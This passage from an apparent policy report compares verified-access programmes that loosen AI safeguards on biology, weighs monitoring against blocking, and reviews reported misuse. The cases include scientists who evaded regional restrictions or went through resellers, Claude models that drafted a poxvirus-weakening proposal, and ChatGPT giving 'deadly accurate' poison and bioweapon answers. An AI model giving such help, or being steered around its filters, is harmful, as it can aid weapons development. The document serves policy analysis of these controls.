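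The Life Sciences Verification Program followed in September. Anthropic says it gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. Press reports describe a standard authorisation, which covers a whole team and needs renewal every year, and a high-risk one, which covers a single project, needs renewal every six months and lifts the blocks on life science. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the newest model in the programme, mentions neither, so these details are less certain than OpenAI's published terms.

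If the reports are right, the two authorisations resemble the top two levels of Carter and Butchello's framework. The shorter renewal period also makes sense, because someone whose intentions change at a random moment would go six months on average before a yearly renewal, but only three before a six-monthly one. Renewal would help only if the reviewer looked at what the team had done with the model and didn't just ask for the same form again.

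Published test results give some idea of what scientists gain from verified access. On a set of long scientific tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 75.3%, so the safeguards made little difference on these tasks. Protein design is different because Anthropic's safeguards restrict it. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and the weaker Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards removed.

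On that test, Opus 5.5 without the blocks would give a protein engineer most of the benefit of Mythos. Anthropic could therefore give some teams a less capable model with looser safeguards and reserve Mythos for those that can show they need it. But the small gap means the safeguards on Opus matter nearly as much as those on Mythos, at least for this kind of work. One benchmark can't show whether the same holds in virology.

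Scientists without an institution may find it harder to get access than independent security researchers do. Anthropic says its verification programme for cybersecurity has three tiers, and people with an ordinary Pro or Max subscription can apply for one of them. The reported authorisations for biology, however, are for teams and projects, and Anthropic describes Mythos users as vetted organisations. A reasonable argument for the difference is that experiments on dangerous organisms need a laboratory and an institution to run it. That argument is less persuasive for a computational biologist who works alone and does no laboratory work.

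Anthropic restricts dual-use biology to vetted users partly because it worries about misuse by governments as well as amateurs. It cites the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state with such a programme can run a legitimate research institute with qualified scientists and a biosafety committee. Vetting is a weak defence against such an applicant, so Anthropic would rely heavily on monitoring how the institute used the model.

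### Monitoring in place of blocking

A filter stops a dangerous answer before the user sees it. A company that lifts the filter for a verified user relies instead on detecting misuse afterwards and knowing who was responsible. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring.

Monitoring flagged requests instead of blocking them is a large improvement for honest scientists. Suppose 5,000 verified scientists each send 20 requests a day and an automated system wrongly flags 1% of those requests. Blocking every flagged request would deny scientists 1,000 legitimate answers a day. With monitoring alone, they would still get those answers, and the company could wait until an account had several flags before asking a person to review it.

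Monitoring lets a malicious user get more answers than blocking does before anyone intervenes. Suppose the user sends 20 dangerous requests a day and the system detects 95% of them. Blocking would let through one answer a day, while monitoring would let through all 20 until someone suspends the account. If review takes two days, the user gets 40 answers, as many as blocking would allow in 40 days.

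Like a rate limit, monitoring therefore works best against projects that need many answers. It can't replace blocking when a single answer would be enough to do the damage. Consistent with this, OpenAI's Special Access Program still blocks weapons-related requests from approved users.

Thirty days is also short compared with most biology projects. If a company deletes each record after 30 days, a reviewer who becomes suspicious in month six can't reread the questions from month one. Keeping records longer would help the reviewer but would worry drug companies, whose questions may reveal a new treatment before they have patented it.

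Anthropic plans to introduce a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run automated monitoring on prompts and answers stored in the customer's own systems, so Anthropic wouldn't have to keep them. Until it is ready, some cybersecurity customers can keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic retains no data, but Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists. Storing the records with the customer would protect trade secrets, but the system would then need safeguards against an administrator altering or deleting them.

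OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, so the organisations with the most capable models get the lighter monitoring. This is sensible if the extra review for Research reliably keeps out dangerous users, but the review could approve a respectable institution without learning anything about a dangerous insider there. Relaxing the blocks for Research customers would be less risky if OpenAI monitored them as strictly as Discovery customers.

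### The programmes compared

In the table, "not stated" means the company documents named above contain no rule on the point. The entries for Anthropic's authorisations and their duration come from press reports.

| | OpenAI: Special Access | OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
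| Unit approved | Institution | Organisation, or one laboratory at a US university | Team with a defensive project | Organisation, for the uses it described | Team, or single high-risk project |
| Main checks | Biosafety, security and intended use | Identity, organisation and intended use | Project plan, biosecurity and security | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply and purpose | Vetting, details not stated |
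| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | One year for a team, six months for a high-risk project |
| Monitoring | OpenAI watches for abuse | Stricter for Discovery than for Research | Not stated | Customer's named lead oversees use | 30-day retention for Mythos models by default |
| After a refusal | Not stated | Follow the decision notice or contact support | Submit a revised proposal | Not stated | Not stated |
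| Countries excluded | Not stated | None named, but the academic plan is only for US universities | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Individuals excluded | Anyone outside a select institution with a contract | Anyone without an eligible organisation | Not stated | Anyone who can't apply for an organisation | Not stated |

None of these documents gives the number of applicants, approvals or refusals, or the usual waiting time. The closest is OpenAI's remark about the quantity of biodefence proposals. Without such figures, nobody outside the companies can estimate the burden on legitimate researchers, which has to be weighed against the benefits of the controls.

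An overall approval rate, even one of 95%, would leave out scientists who saw the requirements and never applied. Average waiting times can also mislead, because a large drug company may have an account manager to chase its application while a small laboratory waits. The companies could publish approvals and waiting times by type of institution and country without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

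### What risk evaluations leave out

Before releasing a powerful model, companies test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, finds that these tests have largely focused on the version offered to ordinary customers. Other arrangements that could change the risk, including verified access, receive less consistent attention.

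An approved scientist gets looser safeguards and usually has training, colleagues and a laboratory too, so a trial in which novices use a public chatbot is weak evidence of what such a person could do. Anthropic did assess the model behind Fable 5 without its safeguards, but measuring what an unrestricted model can do is only part of evaluating a programme. A fuller evaluation would also test whether people can get approved with false documents, and how long the company takes to notice when an approved tester misuses the model.

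The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce biological risks from general-purpose models that pose what the law calls systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how. GovAI argues that the current requirements leave companies too much freedom over how they evaluate these risks and what they tell the EU AI Office. Results are hard to compare because companies use different methods and baselines, and the Office has limited information about how companies respond to warning signs.

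GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

1. Companies should evaluate the biological risks of verified access itself.
2. They should set up processes for monitoring a model after release, escalating concerns and reporting incidents.
3. They should report how well their safeguards work against biological misuse, including deliberate attempts to get around them.
4. They should say in advance what they will do when a model reaches a given level of capability.
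5. They should report biological uplift in a standard format.

The second recommendation is especially relevant to verified access, because the company has replaced some blocking with monitoring. OpenAI's customers must report misuse to it within 24 hours. A regulator would also want to know how quickly OpenAI acts on a report and when it has to tell anyone else.

These recommendations would make the programmes easier to compare, but they wouldn't by themselves ensure that scientists who apply get a decision, or a reason if they are rejected. Some also depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code. Until then, a company could follow the existing Code and still disclose little about its approved users.

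### Who should write the criteria

Companies have good reasons to want control over admission, because they know what their models can do and they release new ones quickly. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 within six months, while some US scientists waited more than a year for the government to settle its rules on high-risk research. A law that listed approved uses for a particular model could be out of date before anyone applied it. OpenAI describes its approach as conservative and argues that trusted access balances strong safeguards with responsible progress in the life sciences.

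The objection is that the companies don't bear all the consequences of their decisions. A company faces lawsuits and public anger if an approved user causes serious harm, but if it rejects a laboratory that would have found a treatment, the harm falls on patients and probably nobody finds out. A company left to itself will therefore tend to be too cautious with unfamiliar applicants. It also has a commercial reason to be lenient with large customers, even though being able to pay for a contract doesn't make an organisation safe.

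Anthropic has a further potential conflict because it does biology research itself. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company has opened a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area and began an effort in June to develop drugs for neglected diseases. An applicant to its verification programme may therefore have to describe unpublished work to a company with its own research interests. Anthropic says it isn't competing with drug and biotech companies, and nothing suggests that it has misused an application. It could still reassure applicants by not letting its laboratory staff see their proposals.

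Governments have already made some of these decisions in place of the companies. After the export controls of June 2026, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Fortune (2026) reports that, at the administration's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6, a general model, to government-approved partners. The government has access to intelligence that companies lack. But when it approves a list of partners instead of setting a public rule, a laboratory that isn't on the list can't tell what it would have to change to get on it.

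The proposed Pathogen Data Board offers a more complete template, with public rules, deadlines and neutral appeals, although it would govern data rather than AI models. A similar body for verified access could require companies to explain refusals, decide within a fixed time and accept evidence from people at little-known institutions. It wouldn't need to decide which virology questions a model may answer, since those change with every release.

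Public standards could also spare scientists from proving the same facts twice. A laboratory that wants to use both GPT-Rosalind and Mythos currently has to apply to two companies. If both accepted the same verification of the laboratory's identity and biosafety arrangements, each company would only have to judge the proposed project. This shared verification would need fast appeals, like the shared list of banned users in Know Your Scientist.

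## Reported misuse by scientists and what it shows about verification

With shared verification, both companies would know that an applicant is a real scientist at a real laboratory. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people who seemed to fit that description had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and also includes hacking, fraud and other misuse. Anthropic withholds the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

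| Subject | Who the user appeared to be | How Anthropic noticed | What Anthropic did | Evidence about intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant proposal on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Civilian researchers planning work at a military institute, through a platform serving dozens of life scientists | Its biology classifier blocked the request, and staff then investigated | Banned the linked accounts and informed governments and other AI companies | The military link worried Anthropic, but the work could also help vaccine developers |
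| Bird flu | A researcher at a credible institution | Not stated | Banned the account | The researcher concealed who they were, but the work could help to spot dangerous natural strains |
| Grant proposal on poxviruses | A customer of a reseller, writing for a state-associated laboratory | Not stated, but the account had links to others already banned | Banned the account | The proposal aimed to weaken the virus |
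| Venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Not stated | Banned the account for breaking regional rules | The stated goal was new painkillers and other drugs |
| Toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Not stated | Banned the account for breaking regional rules | The aims were mostly medical, but the researcher wanted progress reports to stay vague about the agents |

Of these projects, Anthropic's filter clearly blocked only the chikungunya proposal, although headlines said the company had "blocked" the work. The filter limited the bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, but the researcher still exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks. Anthropic thinks the models' help was mainly clerical. Opus 5 drafted the whole poxvirus proposal in about an hour. The venom and toxin research went ahead largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed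 the filter to keep known weapons from novices, not to judge experts' work on new compounds.

The bans also had limits. Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from places where it doesn't offer it, and doesn't say whether the biology alone would have been enough for a ban. The operator of the platform in the chikungunya case regained access within days, and Claude later helped edit documents from the same research.

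### What outside experts made of the cases

People who read the same evidence reached very different conclusions. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

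Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thought it impossible to tell whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes his argument that studying the pathogens isn't suspicious in itself because they are current public health threats, and that the US military also funds infectious-disease research to protect its troops. Koblentz said that evading Anthropic's regional rules could be a sign of secrecy, but that scientists may simply want the best tools for their careers.

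Koblentz's reading seems safer. To judge a project, he would look at the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and any other evidence that the country has a weapons programme. An AI company can check publications and affiliations fairly easily, but finding evidence of a weapons programme usually takes an intelligence service.

Even an honest researcher may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Such a researcher would pass a video call because they would answer every question sincerely.

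### Why the cases can't give a rate of misuse

Anthropic can report only the cases it detected, and it says it chose the most notable and novel ones rather than typical ones. It also had reasons to appear vigilant. Ortutay (2026) points out in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that the report came out while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety. Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, and it opened such a programme the same month. None of this makes the cases false, but outsiders can't check them without the names.

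Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It doesn't say how many of the rest were worrying, or how many scientists at those institutions used Claude without attracting attention, so the search doesn't yield a rate of misuse either. The search didn't cover universities in the United States or Europe, so they can't be compared with these institutions.

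Anthropic says the users in its case studies got around its regional restrictions, which gave it a reason unrelated to biology to look at them. A scientist working on the same project from a supported country, with an honest account, would have broken no regional rule. Anthropic doesn't describe any of the five users as someone it had vetted and approved, so the cases don't directly test a verified-access programme, but they do show what kind of applicant such a programme will have to judge.

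### Reports about ChatGPT users

The main public account of biological misuse at another company is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation based partly on information from current and former employees of AI companies. Pearl (2026) summarises it in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. According to the investigation, hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI said most of the questions concerned poisons. Experts who later reviewed the conversations judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

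OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says the company had no legal duty to tell them, and that executives had reportedly urged staff not to let the models refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says the company may notify the police in "egregious cases", and OpenAI told the *Journal* that it refers threats it considers credible.

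These users sound much more like the people companies designed identity checks for. Some reportedly received instructions simple enough for a high-school student to follow, which a trained virologist wouldn't need. Having to show a passport first might well have deterred many of them, including the merely curious. A rate limit would have done little, since getting one recipe takes only a few messages.

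*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw AI's chief threat as lowering the barrier for less-skilled people and states. Checks that only keep out amateurs would therefore still be useful, even if they did not stop the scientists in Anthropic's report.

### Which controls would have helped with the scientists

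A cap on new accounts would have hurt the resellers most. The account behind the poxvirus proposal served more than a dozen customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days of its creation. Under the earlier example of 10 requests a day for new accounts, each customer would have had less than one request a day, leaving the reseller with little to sell. A single scientist would have coped better, because 3,000 requests took 57 days in that example, which is not long for a research programme.

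Large organisations can get around even a strict per-account cap by opening many accounts. In a separate case, which involved copying Claude's abilities, Anthropic attributes more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba. With a cap of 10 requests a day per account, that many accounts could send more than 35,000 requests a day.

Requiring an identity document might have revealed that some users were in unsupported countries, and it would have made bans last longer. Anthropic already requires identity checks when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported region. But the document identifies only the account holder, so if a reseller passes the check, its dozen customers remain anonymous.

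**Institutional vouching** would have given Anthropic, at the start, the information about the scientists' institutions that it had to piece together from grant proposals and progress reports. In the chikungunya case, the name of the military institute might have been enough for a refusal. The institution's approval would not have been reassuring, because these scientists seem to have been doing work that their institutions or governments supported, and a head of department could honestly have confirmed every detail. The penalties in Know Your Scientist would also have little effect, because an institution won't discipline someone for a project it wants.

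A company could respond by refusing every institution in certain countries. Weber favours denying access to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea because, he says, those states continue to develop biological weapons. Such a rule is easy to apply, but it would exclude the ordinary civilian scientists who accounted for most of the 35 efforts and would not stop a dangerous scientist in any other country.

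Monitoring contributed the most in the reported cases. A request to keep a progress report vague means little on its own but more alongside months of work on toxins. Anthropic concludes that companies need both information about the user's institution and enough stored data to notice such patterns. But the bird flu researcher had already received weeks of help by the time Anthropic discovered the work.

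The classifier had already blocked the requests, but human review let staff connect the chikungunya proposal with the institute behind it. A reviewer still couldn't have determined the purpose of the research. Weber and Koblentz, both experts, would probably have disagreed if they had been on the same review panel.

Reviewers might do better to ask whether the work is too dangerous to assist, whoever is doing it. Research that makes a virus more harmful can lead to an accident or produce knowledge that others misuse, even if the scientist means well. Reviewers can judge this danger from the project plan, but they often can't judge intent from it. Under this approach, some well-meaning scientists would lose help with work that might have led to a vaccine.

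### The 2001 anthrax letters

The best-known alleged insider attack with a biological weapon did not require AI. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and sickened 17 others. The Justice Department closed its investigation in February 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins, a long-time anthrax researcher at the US Army's infectious-disease institute, was the only suspect when he died of an overdose in July 2008, according to an official statement quoted in beSpacific's *Ivins solely responsible for anthrax attacks*.

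No court tested the case against Ivins. According to Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010), investigators said that by 2007 they had traced the spores to a batch he had created and kept in a particular flask. The National Academies later reviewed the laboratory science and questioned whether it could establish the spores' origin on its own. The FBI and the Justice Department published a response in February 2011, listed in the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Documents*. The FBI's conclusion rested on other police work as well as the laboratory science.

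Ivins would have passed every check in Carter and Butchello's framework, even if the FBI was right about him. He had a government employer, a research record and a good reason to work with anthrax, and his colleagues could have confirmed all of it. Stricter identity checks would have confirmed who he was but would not have revealed any intent to misuse anthrax.

Misuse by insiders weakens the case for verification more when a tool adds more to what they can already do. Suppose, for illustration, that eight outsiders and two insiders would misuse a tool, and verification stops six of the outsiders and neither insider. If the tool gives all ten the same uplift and they would do the same damage, verification removes 60% of the expected harm. If each insider would cause 20 times as much expected harm as an outsider, it removes only 12.5%. If the insiders gain nothing from the tool because they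 could already carry out the attack, it removes 75%. This is why Anthropic's finding that its models may now help well-resourced experts matters so much for access controls.

Affiliation may still deter a lone insider, who has a career to lose and knows the company has their name. The anthrax case can't show how often this works, because people who decide against an attack leave no record. Deterrence is likely to be much weaker when the institution directs the work, because the scientist then has no reason to fear their employer. Insider-risk terms in access contracts have the same limit, because they rely on the institution to report its own staff.

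Affiliation also helps investigators after an attack by narrowing the search to people with access, though it can point them to the wrong person. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) has a section on eliminating another scientist as a suspect. Tracing the spores took about six years, and the flask still existed throughout. An AI company that deletes conversations after 30 days would no longer have the relevant ones by then. It could still delete conversations after 30 days but keep a short record, for several years, of who had access to which restricted subjects. That would give investigators a list of names to start from without the company storing years of unpublished research.

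## What earlier access rules did to research, and whom they excluded

When the FBI began to investigate the anthrax letters, it had no complete list of the laboratories that held anthrax bacteria. It asked the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which knew only of those that had sent or received the bacteria since April 1997, because no others had to register. Congress closed this gap in 2001 and 2002 with laws that restrict who may hold the most dangerous pathogens. Scientists have worked under these laws for more than twenty years, and many others have had to apply for access to human genome data. The experience of both groups gives some idea of how access controls affect legitimate research.

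### The US select agent rules

In *Pathogen Security*, Morse (2015) describes the fraud that led to the first rules. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, tried to buy plague bacteria from a culture collection. The collection told him that only established laboratories could open an account, so he faxed it false letterhead that made his home look like one, and it approved his order. Staff became suspicious only when he phoned to ask where the order was and described the experiments he had in mind. Police found three unopened vials in his car. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, because no law at the time forbade him to have the bacteria.

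Under current US rules, a laboratory that holds any listed pathogen or toxin, known as a select agent, must register with the government and accept inspections. Everyone who needs access must pass a security risk assessment. An official at the laboratory requests access for the person, who fills in a form and provides two sets of fingerprints, and the FBI then searches its records (*Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, 2023). The law bars several groups outright, including people convicted of serious crimes, unlawful drug users and anyone who has been committed to a mental institution. It also bars citizens of countries that the United States considers repeated supporters of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents.

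The Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the system, had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024. It granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and barred 18 people, or one for every 234 approvals. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully. The figures don't show whether any of the 18 meant harm, or how many dangerous people never applied because they expected to be rejected.

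### Did research become less productive?

In a 2010 study, Dias and colleagues tried to measure how much the rules had hindered research. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and divided the totals by the funding for each. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules don't cover. The table uses the results that Morse reports, and its last two columns are calculated from them.

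| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper | Increase relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | n/a |

Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, told Grant (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that the cost of research had risen perhaps fivefold for anthrax and twofold for Ebola. Those figures include an increase that also occurred in *Klebsiella* research, which the rules can't have caused. Adjusting for it gives fairer estimates of 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

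Even these figures are probably too high. Funding for anthrax and Ebola rose sharply after 2001, and a field that suddenly gets a lot of money may produce fewer papers per dollar for a while, whatever its rules. Morse adds that the study did not account for the kind of research involved, or for the rising cost of laboratory animals and of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. He also objects that universities were making scientists charge more of their salaries to grants, but this is a weaker objection because that change should have raised the cost of *Klebsiella* papers too. Morse worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, so he is not a neutral critic, but his point about animal experiments is a good one.

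Until 2012 the rules imposed the same controls on every listed agent, yet the cost per paper rose much more for anthrax than for Ebola, so something other than the text of the rules must explain the difference. The new funding may have changed anthrax research more, or Ebola laboratories may already have had much of the security that anthrax laboratories had to add. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the rules made research more expensive, but it can't show by how much.

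Other effects were milder than many scientists had feared. The total number of papers on both pathogens grew, and research spread to more institutions. New authors joined the field, but more of them left than in *Klebsiella* research. Co-authorship between US and foreign scientists increased for Ebola. It declined for anthrax, but in work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The rules governed possession of those bacteria, so it would be surprising if they had caused this decline. These results do not fully support Casman's remark to Grant that the laws inhibited international collaboration.

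Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, told Grant that she needed about a month to get clearance for the highest-security laboratory in 1998. By the time of the interview, a new colleague needed six to nine months to enter even the training laboratory one level below. The Army had its own rules on top of the federal ones, so this is longer than a typical civilian wait. Her laboratory had also been trying for nine months, still without success, to get a German institute's sample of a virus that had killed a US soldier in Afghanistan.

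In surveys that Morse cites, over 20% of select agent researchers in 2004 and 2005 thought the rules were affecting their collaborations, and about 40% had spent research money on security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents considered the personal security check the most effective part of the rules. Such a survey would miss most people who had left the field because of the rules, so it probably overstates support.

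The rules' security benefit is harder to establish than their burden on research. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of losses or accidental releases, but none of theft. Only one sample was confirmed missing in 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed it. This is a good record, but it can't be compared with the years before the rules, because most laboratories didn't have to report anything then. The benefit is also uncertain because someone with microbiology training can isolate many of the listed agents from nature.

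### Which laboratories gave up

In *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) looked for losses that a count of papers would miss. They interviewed people at universities, companies and public laboratories about the 2012 and 2017 updates to the rules. The 2012 update created a top tier for the most dangerous agents, which now requires extra barriers, alarms and continuing assessment of staff. Berger and colleagues interviewed a limited number of people and warn that their findings are illustrative, so the findings show how the rules can drive laboratories out but not how often this happens.

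Clearance takes one to a few months for US citizens and can take much longer for foreigners, whose records are hard to obtain. Until cleared, a new employee can enter the laboratory only with an escort and contributes little. A three-month wait uses up a quarter of a grant year, and scientists can't always carry unspent money forward. Because of these delays, some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners for this work, although the law did not require them to.

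Assessing one person for the top tier can cost more than $2,000. A university can limit the expense by giving only a few people access to a locked room. Public health and veterinary laboratories often can't, because staff share open spaces and test for many diseases in the same rooms. Such a laboratory with 40 employees might have to clear all of them, at a cost of $80,000, even if only three handled the pathogen. Several of these laboratories gave up their top-tier status or their whole registration. Contract research companies coped much better because they could charge the expense to their government-funded clients.

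These losses are worrying because public health and veterinary laboratories are among the places where an attack or a natural outbreak might first be detected. The number of registered institutions fell from over 400 at the end of 2012 to 230 at the end of 2024, and the number of approved people fell by about a third. The rules may not be the only cause, since funding and research priorities also changed. The decline seems to have stopped. The programme gained four institutions in 2024, and the three that withdrew said they no longer needed the agents.

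France went further in one respect by regulating any sample with more than 500 base pairs of anthrax DNA, according to *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* (2024). At first, officials applied the rule even when harmless microbes had exactly the same sequence. Many laboratories didn't want the endless tracking, and some collections of microbes were destroyed. The Institut Pasteur ended its anthrax research in 2015, though the paper doesn't blame the rules alone. Officials had to narrow the 500-base-pair rule, which failed in the same way as an AI filter that reacts to a word regardless of context.

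AI access only partly resembles these regimes. A laboratory that handles pathogens has to pay for walls, alarms and inventories that a user of a hosted model doesn't need, so verified access to an AI model should not be expected to multiply the cost of research by 3.7. The US rules also apply only to physical material. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026), they cover synthetic genetic material that can produce a listed virus, but not shorter dangerous sequences.

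The experience with vetting people applies better. Fixed requirements burden small institutions most, whether they call for a fence or for the named insider-threat lead that OpenAI asks its biology customers to appoint. Slow background checks can also shut out foreign scientists even when no rule excludes them.

### Waiting for genome data

Controls on human genome data involve no physical barriers, so in that respect they are closer to controls on AI access. The largest US collection, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), belongs to NIH. According to *PP-GWAS* (2025), an applicant must be a qualified researcher and submit a certificate from their institution and, where applicable, an ethics approval. A data access committee then decides whether the planned research fits the conditions attached to the data.

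The table lists published waiting times. The first three rows come from users or a service's own records, and the last three are the times data holders tell applicants to expect.

| Source | Data | Time to a decision or to access |
|---|---|---|
| *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (2014) | dbGaP, 80 users surveyed | Under 3 months for 37.5%, and 3 to 4 months for another 37.5% |
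| *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (2019) | Cancer genomes, experience at one US university | 2 to 3 months on average for simple cases, up to 6 for complicated ones |
| *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* (2020) | Dementia studies | Median of 28 days and mean of 40 for a committee decision |
| *Integrating whole genome and transcriptome sequencing to characterize the genetic architecture* (2025) | Three US health studies | 3 to 9 weeks |
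| *Role of stem-like cells in chemotherapy resistance and relapse* (2025) | Leukaemia cells | Usually within 10 working days |
| *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss* (2026) | dbGaP, one dataset | Typically several weeks |

The table can't establish whether waiting times have fallen since 2014, because its rows measure different things. A committee's response time leaves out the time before an application reaches the committee. At the University of California, Santa Cruz, applications first went through several internal reviews, including one by the university's lawyers. An AI company that reported only its own decision time would also leave out the weeks that a customer's legal department spent on the contract.

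Among the 30 dbGaP users who had applied more than once, the latest wait was about as long as the first. This suggests that inexperienced applicants weren't the main cause of the delay, though 30 people is a small group. Most of the cancer data agreements also expired after a year, and the scientists then had to report on their progress and apply again.

Getting data across a border was even harder. When the Santa Cruz team wanted data from a Canadian partner, the partner believed that the USA PATRIOT Act, which also tightened the select agent rules, prevented it from letting the team download the raw files. The two sides needed new agreements and the approval of Canada's Finance Ministry, which took over six months to get.

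Scientists who need several datasets are more likely to face delays. The dementia platform holds data from about 40 studies, and each study's committee makes its own decision. If a scientist needs data from five studies, and each committee independently has an even chance of replying within 28 days, the chance that all five reply in that time is only about 3%. The platform also closes an application if a committee hasn't answered within 200 days.

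Many access committees have little capacity to handle requests faster. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health* (2024), a global survey of committee members, found that 37% of committees require all members to process every request, and 41% require a unanimous decision. Most receive fewer than ten requests a month, but 17% receive more than 100. For 71% of the members surveyed, committee work wasn't explicitly part of their job description.

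Refusal rates and the amount of research that the delays prevented are much harder to find than waiting times. The dbGaP survey collected waiting times only from people who had obtained data, so the waits in the table leave out anyone who gave up or used an open dataset instead.

These committees also have a different task from an AI company's reviewers. They protect the privacy of people who gave their DNA to research, so they mainly check whether a project fits what those people agreed to. They don't usually have to make the harder judgment of whether the applicant might build a weapon. Delays as long as theirs would also do more damage in AI. A genome dataset is still useful after a three-month wait, but at the pace of Anthropic's recent releases, the same wait could take up half of a model's time as the newest version.

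### Registration, split releases and data too sensitive to publish

Carter and Butchello discuss several resources that require less of their users, including GISAID. Most scientists can register with GISAID in minutes, but someone without an institutional email address can't register at all.

AlphaFold 3 avoids that problem with its open server, and requires an affiliation only for access to the weights. The company behind ESM3 offers its main model through an API and a smaller version openly for academic research. Both arrangements widened access, but they provide little evidence of how well a security check works, because developers also use such splits to protect their business. AlphaFold 3's affiliation rule prevents a biologist at a harmless start-up from downloading the weights, but could still let a dangerous biologist at a university do so.

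Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science arranged a tiered release for their screening study, mainly for security reasons. Some of the study's data and tools could help someone get past the software that screens DNA orders, so publishing all of it would have been reckless. But other scientists need the material to check the results and improve screening.

One of Carter and Butchello's six anonymised case studies covers an organisation with very similar material. The table shows what the subject of each study asked of users, or planned to ask, and what it found difficult.

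| Resource | Who gets access | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data and a tool from a study of DNA screening | Planned: people with a verified identity, a link to the life sciences and a reasonable explanation, who sign an agreement | Staff time for each applicant, legal fees and export rules |
| A small foundation's datasets for training AI | People who ask by email, mostly ones the foundation already knows | No single licence suited everyone who contributed data |
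| A US national laboratory's biodefence tools | Vetted collaborators, with the most sensitive systems available only on site and under supervision | Scientists' strong expectation of openness |
| An international collaboration's vaccine tools | Not settled, but many users around the world will need vetting | Export controls, legal liability and rules that work across countries |
| A funder's models of health and disease | Not settled, but possibly people with academic credentials | Little guidance on which safeguards suit which risk |
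| A US national laboratory's epidemic model | Federal agencies, which receive briefings instead of the model | Heavy computing needs, and few journals that accept results without the model |

The two national laboratories could easily pay for staff, computers and lawyers, but the small organisations struggled to. The cost of managed access can therefore exclude developers as well as users. A small group that can't afford to check applicants has to choose between publishing everything and sharing only with people it knows. The second option is cheap and fairly safe, but it excludes newcomers.

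Half of these organisations were still designing their systems, so the cases are better evidence of how hard controls are to set up than of how they affect users.

### Who is left out

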